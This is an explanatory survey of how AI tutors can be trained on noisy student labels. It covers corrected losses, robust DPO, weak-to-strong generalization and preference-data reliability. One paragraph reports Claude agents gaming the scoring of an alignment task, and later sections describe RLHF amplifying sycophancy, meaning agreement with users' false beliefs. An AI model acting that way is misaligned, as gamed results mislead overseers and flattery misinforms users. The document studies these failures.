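Let ℓ be the ordinary penalty and suppose that a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random. The corrected penalty, c, should on average equal the ordinary penalty on the true label. This gives two equations, one for each label that might be true:

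(1 − ε) × c(true) + ε × c(opposite) = ℓ(true)

(1 − ε) × c(opposite) + ε × c(true) = ℓ(opposite)

Solving them gives

c(label) = [(1 − ε) × ℓ(label) − ε × ℓ(opposite)] / (1 − 2ε)

With a flip rate of 30 percent, the corrected penalty is 1.75 times the ordinary penalty for the label, minus 0.75 times the penalty for its opposite. Suppose a program has a bug and the tutor gives "bug" a probability of 80 percent. The ordinary penalty is 0.22 if the label says "bug" and 1.61 if it says "no bug". The corrected penalties are −0.82 and 2.65. Since 70 percent of labels are right, the average is

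0.7 × (−0.82) + 0.3 × 2.65 ≈ 0.22

which is what the tutor would have received from a correct label. A single penalty can be negative, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out, and only the average has to come out right.

The correction is most useful when the two kinds of mistake have different rates. Suppose students miss 60 percent of bugs but report a bug in only 5 percent of programs that have none. A majority vote would get most buggy programs wrong. But if the college knows both rates, it can tell that a program flagged by 40 percent of students almost certainly has a bug, because only about 5 percent would have flagged it if it had none. The corrected penalty for unequal rates uses both rates, and it works as long as they add up to less than 100 percent.

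### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied the same formula to comparisons in *Provably Robust DPO*. The opposite of a comparison is the same pair with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

If people would prefer an explanation with probability p but a fraction ε of their choices are flipped, the share who appear to prefer it is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). When 30 percent of choices are flipped, a true preference of 80 percent looks like 62 percent. Ordinary training would fit a reward gap of 0.49, and correcting for the flips restores it to 1.39.

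The correction needs more data, because correct labels have to cancel out the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs when all the labels are correct, where ε is the flip rate. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 percent, 6 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent.

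In a test of robust DPO, GPT-2 was trained to write positive movie reviews, and a separate program scored how positive each review was. With 40 percent of the training comparisons flipped at random, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as training on correct comparisons.

That experiment satisfied the method's assumption exactly, because the researchers introduced the mistakes themselves. For real conversations, nobody knew the flip rate, so the researchers tried values from 10 to 40 percent and found that 10 worked best. With that setting, robust DPO improved the win rate of a Llama 2 model by 51 percent over its starting point, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO.

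### Estimating the rate, and getting it wrong

The simplest way to estimate an error rate is to have the lecturer check some of the labels. With 200 checked labels and a true rate of 30 percent, the estimate will usually be within about 6 percentage points. Another way is to try several rates and see which works best, as Chowdhury and colleagues did.

Researchers can also estimate the error rate from the labels alone. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) trains a model to predict which label people will give, then takes the lowest probability the model assigns to each label. Suppose the lowest predicted chance of any program being labeled "no bug" is 20 percent. If that program certainly has a bug, the 20 percent must be mistakes, so students miss bugs 20 percent of the time.

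For beginners, this estimate would probably be much too low. The program least likely to be labeled "no bug" will have a mistake that almost everyone spots, such as a missing colon. The estimate might be 2 percent, even though the same students miss 70 percent of bugs involving copied lists.

Overestimating the error rate does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose every student prefers the right explanation, but 30 percent of choices are flipped by mistake, so only 70 percent choose it. The correction estimates the true preference as (0.7 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed error rate. If the college assumes 20 percent, the result is 83 percent, which is too low but still favors the right explanation. If it assumes 35 percent, the result is 117 percent. Because no probability can be that high, training keeps pushing the tutor toward more extreme preferences without reaching a best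 fit.

The same thing happens when the assumed rate is right on average but some questions are easier than others. If the college assumes a 30 percent flip rate on every question, an easy comparison on which 95 percent of students agree gets a corrected agreement of 163 percent.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped comparisons according to features such as answer length, then trained a billion-parameter model and checked how often it ranked new pairs correctly. With 40 percent of comparisons flipped, the model ranked 51.9 percent of pairs correctly when trained with ordinary DPO and 47.7 percent, slightly below chance, with robust DPO. It ranked 70.8 percent correctly when trained with a method that estimated a separate flip rate for each comparison.

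If the estimated rate for a comparison is above one half, this method can train the model toward the answer that the contributor rejected. In principle, it could therefore correct a mistake that most people make, if a measurable feature marks the comparisons where they make it. For the list bug, a line such as `b = a` might be enough. However, Xu and colleagues chose flips that depended on the kind of features their method uses. The method also relies on the partly trained model to identify wrong choices, so it has the same weakness as RE-PO if the model starts with the misconception.

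Robust DPO has also had trouble on data whose labels nobody deliberately flipped. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a Llama 3 model had a length-corrected win rate of 37.3 percent with robust DPO and 40.8 percent with ordinary DPO. They also tested Hölder-DPO, from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, which doesn't need an error rate because it removes the influence of extreme outliers. It beat ordinary DPO on Mistral, 30.1 percent to 28.5, but not on Llama 3, where it scored 39.3 percent. Removing the influence of outliers may also mean ignoring correct answers when most students get a question wrong.

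### Where a class of beginners breaks the assumptions

Each of these methods works by assuming something about how people make mistakes, and beginners would break at least one assumption of each.

| Method | What it assumes about mistakes | What beginners do |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | People err independently, at the same rate on every question with the same true answer | Share misconceptions and fail on particular topics |
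| Item difficulty | Hard questions reduce capable people to guessing at worst | Give the same wrong answer to misleading questions |
| Peer-grading model | Each grader has a steady bias, and biases differ between graders | Overrate the same kinds of work |
| REALM | Mistakes are random guesses, and each person's reliability is fixed | Make predictable mistakes that depend on the topic |
| RE-PO | Each person is equally reliable on every comparison | Judge some topics well and others badly |
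| Corrected loss and robust DPO | Flip rates don't vary with the content | Make few mistakes on easy questions and many on hard ones |
| Separate flip rate per comparison | Measurable features predict where people go wrong | Go wrong because of what a program does, which may not show in its length |

Shared misconceptions do the most damage because they make unreliable people look reliable. Suppose Ben and Chloe are still right 60 percent of the time, but they learned from the same misleading video and always give the same answer. Ana, who is right 90 percent of the time, agrees with each of them on 58 percent of programs, as before. The best-fitting Dawid-Skene estimates of accuracy are 100 percent for Ben and Chloe and 58 percent for Ana. Discounting answers by estimated reliability would be less accurate than trusting Ana alone, and no more accurate than a majority vote.

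The corrected loss can also make a shared mistake worse. Only 30 percent of the class prefers the right explanation of the list bug. If the college assumes that 30 percent of choices are random flips, it estimates the true preference for the right explanation as (0.3 − 0.3)/0.4, or zero, and so treats a 70 percent majority for the misconception as unanimous.

Some of the other problems are easier to fix, such as contributors who are reliable in one subject but not in another. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested a version of REALM that gives each contributor a separate reliability for each subject. In one test, three contributors were each good at a different subject and bad at the other two. The largest model scored 61.4 percent with this version, compared with 54.9 with ordinary fine-tuning and 64.8 with correct labels. A college could do the same for topics such as lists, loops and functions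 if it tagged each exercise by topic.

But splitting the data this way leaves fewer labels for each estimate. If a student is right 70 percent of the time on lists and labels 20 such programs, their score could easily fall anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, even against an answer key. Huang and colleagues found that the contributors with the lowest reliability scores were mostly people who had labeled very little. Pooling labels over a whole term would help, but a student's reliability changes with practice.

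When most of the class misunderstands the list bug, the college can correct the error by discounting only if the students who understand lists are much more accurate than their classmates on other questions. Suppose three of ten students explain the bug correctly. If those three are right 90 percent of the time on other questions and the other seven 60 percent, the weighted odds favor the correct explanation by 43 to 1. If the three are right 70 percent of the time and the seven 65 percent, the odds favor the misconception by 6 to 1.

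## The view that a capable model outgrows its teachers

Discounting depends on finding the students who are right. A capable model may not need those students, because its pretraining text already included a great deal of Python and many discussions of why `b = a` doesn't copy a list. On this view, the tutor needs the class's labels only to identify the task, such as telling correct explanations from incorrect ones, and not to learn programming. The labels can serve that purpose even if many of them are wrong.

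Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and outperforms the supervisor. The name comes from 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI.

### What imperfect labels can draw out

Burns and colleagues made each supervisor by training a small language model on correct labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. They measured the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of a larger model trained on correct labels. The "performance gap recovered" is the share of that gap the larger model closes when it learns from the supervisor's labels instead.

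In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), which uses models that anyone can download, GPT-2 judged answers to science questions correctly 64.7 percent of the time. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.9 percent after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4 percent after training on correct ones. Training on GPT-2's labels therefore recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between GPT-2 and the larger model trained on correct labels, or 46 percent of the gap. On yes-or-no questions about a short passage, the larger model recovered only 4 percent of the gap.

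The original results varied just as much. Across 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to more than 40 percent when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the model it trained. Results were worst in reward modeling, where models usually recovered about 10 percent and almost never more than 20. That matters for the college because RLHF relies on a reward model. Burns and colleagues could not explain why reward modeling was so much harder. Training the larger model first on the text of the answers, without showing which ones people had preferred, added 10 to 20 points.

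Other tests suggest that the larger models already had much of the knowledge they needed. On many tasks, the largest ones did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after training on correct labels. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. A probe trained on correct labels was right 72 percent of the time on the original model. Training the model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels made the correct distinction easier to find in its activations, and a new probe was then right 78 percent of the time. Full training on correct labels reached 82 percent.

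One objection is that the pretraining text may have included questions like those in the tests, with answers. An experiment addressed this by using image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. An older image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy supervised one such model, which then reached 64.2 percent, against a ceiling of 74.9. So a model can outperform its supervisor without earlier exposure to the answers. For an introductory programming course, earlier exposure would be an advantage anyway.

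### Which mistakes a model copies

A model trained on someone's labels can also learn to predict that person's answers, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues found that their models copied some of the supervisor's mistakes, and how many depended heavily on how easy they were to imitate. In one experiment they built supervisors whose answers the larger model could reproduce exactly, and training on those answers brought hardly any improvement. When they scattered the same number of errors at random, the trained model became much more accurate than its labels.

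In the most extreme version, every question included the supervisor's verdict, so copying was trivial. The share of the gap that models recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Conversation logs can create similar conditions. A student who writes "I think `b` is a copy" and then rates the tutor's answer has put their verdict into the training example.

Larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues warn that this result may be too optimistic for human supervisors. Pretraining text contains many human misconceptions, so a language model has had much more practice at predicting those than at predicting the mistakes of a small language model.

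Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem about which errors get through. It covers models that predict numbers, such as scores. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the trained model's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Under their assumptions,

error of trained model ≤ error of supervisor − misfit

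where each error is an average squared difference from the truth.

Suppose a class scores explanations with an average squared error of 5. Overrating long explanations accounts for 3 of that, and the other 2 comes from the font each explanation appeared in, which was unrelated to its length or quality. The tutor receives only the text, so when it trains on the class's scores, it can reproduce the preference for length but not the effect of the font. Its error is therefore 3, and the 2 it didn't reproduce is the misfit.

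The proof uses the Pythagorean theorem. Each complete set of scores is a point, and the average squared difference between two sets is the squared distance between their points. The sets of scores that the tutor can produce form a flat surface. The true scores lie on that surface, and the class's scores lie above it. Training takes the tutor to the point on the surface closest to the class's scores, directly below them. The three points make a right triangle, so the squared lengths of the two shorter sides, 3 and 2, add up to the squared length of the longest, 5.

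The college could calculate the misfit without an answer key, since it only compares the tutor with the class. But a large misfit is a good sign only if the tutor can produce the true scores. Otherwise the tutor might just be too limited to match the class's scores. The theorem also requires that a mixture of any two scoring rules available to the tutor is also available to it, which holds if training adjusts only the last layer of the network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and the cross-entropy loss. For networks that don't meet the mixing condition, the paper analyzes combinations of several models, which leave an extra error that shrinks as the number of models grows.

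The theorem helps little with the list bug. "Assignment makes a copy" is a simple rule that any capable language model can represent, so a tutor that fits the class's labels as closely as possible will inherit the mistake. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a different line of theory, in which models can correct a supervisor's errors when those errors are sparse and have correctly labeled examples around them. The list bug doesn't meet these conditions, because the programs most similar to a copied-list program are other copied-list programs, and most of the class gets those wrong too.

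### Stopping before the model fits the mistakes

The misfit theorem describes a model that has fitted its labels as well as it can, but training can stop before then. When the supervisor was much weaker than the model it trained, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap in reward modeling and 15 more on the language tasks.

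However, finding the best time to stop training requires correct answers. When the researchers chose it by agreement with the supervisor's labels, they gained only about 5 of the 15 points on the language tasks. A college could do better by having the lecturer answer a small set of questions and checking the tutor against those answers during training.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows mathematically how a model can answer correctly before it has fitted its training labels. In the paper's artificial data, some examples contain an easy clue to the answer, some a hard clue, and some both. The weak supervisor learns only the easy clue and guesses when that clue is missing.

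In a programming course, the easy clue might be a visibly wrong printout and the hard clue a line such as `b = a`. When a program has both, beginners correctly report a bug because of the printout. The tutor can then learn that the assignment is also associated with bugs, and apply that to programs that don't print anything. This works only if enough programs contain both clues. With plenty of data, the model in the proof gets almost every new example right while it still disagrees with many of its training labels. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, training the model further, until it fitted all of those labels, returned its error rate to about the supervisor's level.

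The supervisor is right half the time when it sees only the hard clue. A class with a misconception would be wrong most of the time, so the tutor would get consistent evidence against the correct answer.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) give a more detailed account of how weak labels draw out what a model learned in pretraining, a process they call feature elicitation. They represent the feature that matters for a task as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Pretraining narrows the search to a small part of that space, and the supervisor's outputs identify the exact direction.

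The number of training steps provably grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the number of dimensions that pretraining has left open. If pretraining has narrowed 10,000 dimensions to 100, training takes on the order of 1,000 steps, and the other 9,900 dimensions add almost nothing to that number. A model that stops training at this point also keeps the features it had learned for other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores in the same setting made the model lose some of them.

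The proof covers small two-layer networks and assumes that the supervisor has already found nearly the right direction. The supervisor's errors limit the accuracy that the proof guarantees. The proof therefore better explains how a model can learn quickly from a mostly sound supervisor than how a model could overcome a widespread misconception.

Theorists still disagree about what makes the effect possible. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations: the trained model has more capacity than its supervisor, its training includes stronger limits on what it can fit, or its training stops earlier. The paper then examines whether the effect requires any of these advantages. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that, in its mathematical framework, ordinary training on weak labels doesn't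 converge on the correct answers even with unlimited data.

### Relying on the model's own answers

Another way to limit copying is to give the model's own judgment some weight during training. Burns and colleagues did this with a confidence loss, which mixes the supervisor's label with the model's prediction, rounded to 0 or 100 percent.

Suppose the class gives the correct explanation of the list bug a probability of 30 percent, and the tutor gives it 60 percent. Rounding the tutor's prediction up to 100 and averaging it with the class's 30 gives a training target of 65 percent, so training favors the correct explanation, against the majority of the class. If the tutor had started at 40 percent, its prediction would have rounded down to zero, making the target 15 percent, which is worse than the class's labels alone.

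With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this method raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. It is less reliable with other models. When Lang and colleagues tried it on the questions about short passages, the trained model scored 62.2 percent, lower than its GPT-2 supervisor's 64.9 percent.

Lang and colleagues instead use the supervisor's labels only where the model probably lacks the answer. They first train the model to predict whether it will get a question right, using other datasets with correct answers. If the predicted chance is above 80 percent, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, accuracy rose from 77.9 to 83.3 percent on the science questions and from 65.9 to 68.6 percent on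 the passages. Both were well below their ceilings of 93.4 and 89.9 percent.

This approach might suit the college, which has answer keys for old exercises. If the tutor usually gets list programs right, it could use its own answer instead of the class's. But it has to predict accurately whether it will be right on those programs, and a tutor that shares the class's misconception may wrongly predict that it will be.

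The college could also ask beginners to label only easy programs, where they make few mistakes, and hope that the tutor generalizes to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this idea by training models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average and on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they trained on. On the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

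AI systems have since found much stronger methods, at least for one pair of models. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compared human researchers with Claude agents on a task in which a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving the best published methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97 percent. Anthropic also reported that the agents had gamed the scoring in ways it didn't anticipate. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared in production.

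### When the supervisor meets unfamiliar material

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of material it learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption they tested, the larger model trained on those labels ended up less accurate than its supervisor.

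The trained model outperformed its supervisor on familiar material but not on unfamiliar material. On ordinary photographs, the supervisor was right 54.9 percent of the time and the model it trained 66.8 percent, compared with 74.5 percent when trained on correct labels. On satellite images from a different period, the supervisor scored 26.2 percent and the trained model 25.7 percent, compared with 59.7 percent when trained on correct labels.

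The problem was smaller in the text tests, where all the models stayed at least slightly ahead of their supervisors under ordinary training. When the supervisor labeled product reviews by people whose writing it hadn't seen before, one model scored 68.6 percent against the supervisor's 68.2, with a ceiling of 72.2. Jeon and colleagues improved on these results by training the larger model to give more weight to the better of several supervisors.

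Beginners meet unfamiliar material every week. A class that labels loops well in October may start labeling programs with dictionaries in November, and the college can't assume the tutor will still outperform the class. Overconfidence would add to the problem, since *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilize training entirely when the material changes.

### A test with beginners' explanations

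All the supervisors so far have been models. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (Pădurean, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test with students. The test took place in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland, where most of the roughly 750 students had little or no earlier experience. Near the end of the course, each student acted as a tutor and explained the bugs in three programs from a set of 30.

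The students first had to find an input that made the program fail and give both the wrong output and the correct one. About 68 percent managed this on the easiest of the three problems and 42 percent on each of the others. Everyone then saw a corrected version of the program and wrote an explanation of the bug. The researchers had 1,920 explanations after removing blank entries. An expert checked 300 of them and found 77.3 percent correct. The rate was 84.3 percent for students who had found a failing input and 68.0 percent for those who hadn't.

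The researchers dropped a few very short or very long explanations but did not try to remove wrong ones. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama3-8B and Phi3, to imitate the remaining 1,903. They did not try DPO, which the same mistakes may affect differently. Each fine-tuned model then explained all 30 programs, and two experts judged the results. For comparison, the experts also judged explanations from the original models with two prompts. The basic prompt asked only for feedback. The engineered prompt asked for a description of the bugs and then a friendly hint of a sentence or two that didn't give away the answer. The table shows the percentage of explanations the experts judged correct.

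| Model | Basic prompt | Engineered prompt | Trained on students' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 56.7 | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| Phi3 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.3 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.7 | 96.7 | not tested |

Both trained models were right more often than the students, and more often than the same models with either prompt. One program was supposed to add up the positive numbers in an array but added their positions instead. With the engineered prompt, Llama3-8B's feedback included a hint about this error, followed by an instruction to check a condition that was already correct. After training, its feedback was only that the program was adding the index of each element rather than its value.

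Part of the improvement over the basic prompt probably came from brevity, as Pădurean and colleagues suggest. Llama3-8B's explanations averaged 256 words with that prompt and 48 after training, and a longer explanation has more room for mistakes. But brevity can't explain the advantage over the engineered prompt, which produced explanations of only about 28 words.

The task was also easier than tutoring usually is. Every prompt included a failing test and the corrected program, so the models could see what had changed and describe the bug without having to find it. The students had the same help, and the researchers expect beginners to make more mistakes without it.

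The researchers also didn't describe setting any programs aside for testing. The models seem to have been tested on the same 30 programs they were trained on, which had an average of 63 student explanations each. If most of the explanations of a program were right, a model could do well by repeating the most common one. The result may therefore come from students' mistakes canceling out, as in a vote, rather than from the models' own knowledge. Testing the models on new programs would help separate these possibilities, especially if most of the class had explained those programs wrongly.

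The measurement is also rough because each of the thirty programs counts for 3.3 percentage points. The trained Phi3's lead over Phi3 with an engineered prompt equals two and a half programs. Pădurean and colleagues report no sign that the models had picked up students' misconceptions, but each trained model gave only about four wrong explanations, so there was little to examine.

The most important missing comparison is with a model trained only on correct explanations. Without it, nobody can calculate how much of the gap the models recovered or tell whether the wrong explanations did any harm. Llama3-8B might have reached the same 87 percent without the wrong explanations, or it might have reached 97. The experts had identified only about 232 correct explanations, so a fair comparison would have required checking many more or training both versions on a much smaller set.

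## The view that training absorbs mistakes and strengthens them

The Auckland models learned by imitating students, and perfect imitation would have repeated the students' mistakes only as often as the students made them. Training on people's preferences can make mistakes more frequent, because it pushes a model toward whatever contributors choose more often. A mistake that appeals to 60 percent of them can end up in almost every answer. Researchers who take the pessimistic view expect this to happen in practice, because much besides correctness influences people's choices between two answers.

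### How a slight preference grows

Suppose the college asks students to compare explanations that are equally good, except that one in each pair opens with "Great question!" The praise doesn't help anyone find a bug, but 60 percent of students choose the explanation that has it. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model fits these choices best if it values the praise at

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4 points

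Recall that RLHF, at its optimum, weights each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. For two explanations that differ only in the praise, everything else cancels out, and training multiplies the odds of praise by

e^(0.4/β), which is the same as (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

The odds of opening with praise are multiplied by only 1.5 when β is 1, but by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, when β is 0.1. At the lower value, a tutor that used to open one answer in 20 with praise would do so in three out of four. Even a 52–48 preference would more than double the odds at that value.

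Unnecessary praise does little harm if the explanation after it is correct, and the highest-scoring answers will have both. The problem arises when the tutor has to choose between being correct and having the feature that people like. If a student mistakenly writes "`b` is a copy, right?", the tutor can't both agree and be correct. Suppose agreement adds 0.4 points to an answer's score and correctness adds only 0.2, because students pick the correct explanation 55 percent of the time when nothing else differs. The wrong answer then scores 0.2 points higher, and at a β of 0.1 training multiplies its odds by about 8.

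Like the earlier calculations, this one is idealized. A real reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and may reward something that often accompanies praise, such as length, instead of praise itself. Training may stop early, and other reward signals may counteract the effect. The value of β is also hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The real effect could be much smaller than 58-fold, or larger if training leads the model to answers that the reward model badly overrates.

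### When a user is wrong

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They prove that sycophancy is higher at the RLHF optimum than in the starting model exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average e^(reward/β) than its correcting answers, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the penalty is strong, sycophancy increases if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy when the penalty is weak.

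Training can make a tutor less sycophantic even when students prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose students choose the agreeing explanation 60–40 in nine pairs out of ten, but the correction in the tenth is so clear that they choose it 99 to 1. In log-odds, each of the nine pairs favors agreement by 0.4, and the tenth favors correction by 4.6. Correction comes out about 0.1 ahead on average, so gentle training makes the tutor slightly less sycophantic.

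Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident in its own knowledge has almost no sycophancy for training to amplify. But that protection can fail when β is low, as it did in the earlier example of a tutor that started out right 99 times in 100.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions with known answers, then generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting answers for each question. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

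The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. This was largely expected, since the researchers used reward scores both to sort the questions and to pick the answers. In a separate comparison without this problem, a model that had gone through RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than its counterpart that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

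They also conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who asked a question also judges the answers. Someone who shares the misconception in the question is likely to prefer the answer that confirms it. They haven't tested this, but the college would collect its feedback this way, with students rating answers to their own questions.

### How reliable preference data are

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73 percent of the time in 2022. If every comparison had a right answer and they made mistakes independently, each would have been right about 84 percent of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. But contractors who make the same mistake also agree, so shared errors can't be detected from the agreement rate.

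One way around this is to use judges from outside the group. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared human choices in Anthropic-HH, a widely used collection of comparisons, with the scores of eight leading reward models. All eight models matched the human choice in 37 percent of comparisons, four to seven matched it in another 37 percent, one to three in 19 percent, and none in 7 percent. In one comparison where none matched, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The contributor rejected an answer suggesting a bed and toys and chose one that suggested asking the dog.

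Reward models learn from human preferences too, so they may share people's weakness for certain styles. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three annotators reread 160 of the comparisons and explain their judgments. The annotators could also mark both answers as good or both as bad, which the original contributors couldn't do. The more reward models had agreed with a label, the more often the annotators agreed with it.

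The researchers used the annotators' notes to identify six sources of unreliability. The table shows the percentage of problem cases that they traced to each source. The first column covers comparisons where all eight reward models and most of the annotators rejected the original label.

| Source | Reward models and annotators rejected the label | Both answers were bad | Annotators disagreed with one another |
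|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabeling | 64 | 0 | 2 |
| Highly subjective question | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6 | 25 | 29 |
| Different thresholds for the same criteria | 6 | 0 | 37 |
| Both answers made harmful suggestions | 9 | 39 | 0 |
| Both answers were wrong or irrelevant | 9 | 36 | 4 |

Clear mislabeling explains most of the first column, but that column comes from only 7 percent of the dataset. Even if 64 percent of that group were mislabeled, the mislabeled comparisons would make up less than 5 percent of the dataset. Much of the remaining problem came from disagreement about what makes an answer good, or from a form that made contributors choose between two bad answers.

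The same person can also give different ratings to the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that one person had given to identical or nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset with ratings out of 100. In 20 percent of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, people's ratings of requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time.

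If these inconsistencies were random, they would mostly average out, but in PluriHarms the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests an average of 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The measurements also don't establish the paper's broader argument that much RLHF data doesn't record genuine preferences.

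In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that the strain of the work is another source of shared error. People who spend their days reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. In the paper's example, a fifth of comparisons come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, so an even split becomes 53–47. The reward model then scores the comforting answer 0.12 points higher, which at a β of 0.1 more than triples the odds of that answer.

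Such a bias would also be hard to detect, because people who work for the same contractor under the same conditions don't provide independent evidence. The paper uses a standard formula from survey statistics to calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are as informative as about 48 independent raters. All of these figures are illustrative, since the paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no measurements. Most of the evidence it cites about strain comes from content moderators, who do different work.

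### What training does with biased choices

Researchers need to know which choices are wrong to see what a model does with mistakes like these, so they often create the mistakes themselves. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger known errors of judgment, such as anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the first number they see. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and the simulated contributors preferred the biased one three times out of four.

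Before training, a seven-billion-parameter model chose the sound answer 42.4 percent of the time. After training with a reward model fitted to these preferences, only a quarter of which were correct, it did so 1.8 percent of the time. The trained model was wrong more often than the preferences it learned from, which is the kind of amplification the formula predicts. When the simulated contributors were right half the time, the trained model scored 47.9 percent.

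### Weak supervisors and hurried people

Real contributors write examples as well as compare answers, and both can contain mistakes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested the usual training sequence, imitation followed by DPO, under these conditions in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*.

In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable person. It learned from correct solutions to half of the problems, then wrote solutions to the other half, many of them wrong. A second version learned to choose the better of two answers. A larger model trained on the first version's solutions, then went through several rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO) using the second version's choices. The researchers tested four such pairings on mathematical word problems, database queries and general instructions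 that included some unsafe requests.

In all four pairings, the larger model outperformed the small model whose examples it imitated, but it did far worse than the same model trained on correct examples. DPO, which was meant to close some of that gap, brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. On the word problems, a seven-billion-parameter model had 32 percent accuracy after one round of DPO on all of the small model's choices, and 36 percent when the researchers kept only the 15 percent of choices about which the small model was most confident.

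To find out why, Ye and colleagues varied the drift penalty and the quality of the choices. When the choices were always correct, DPO improved the larger model, and a weaker penalty worked better. When the small model made the choices, a weak penalty lowered accuracy because the larger model learned from the small model's errors. Only a narrow range of strong penalties gave any improvement. But a strong penalty also keeps the larger model close to its starting point, which included mistakes learned from the examples. The model had to change a lot to correct them, and with unreliable choices that much change risked lowering its accuracy.

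### Using comparisons to repair the examples

Ye and colleagues found a better use for the same comparisons, which they call iterative label refinement. The comparisons decide which training examples to replace:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it didn't see. A model tends to repeat the mistakes in its own training examples, so its answers to unfamiliar questions are more likely to be improvements.
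3. Ask the contributor to compare each new answer with the original, and replace the original if the new one wins. In the experiments with small models, at most 15 percent of examples could change in each round.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples, and repeat.

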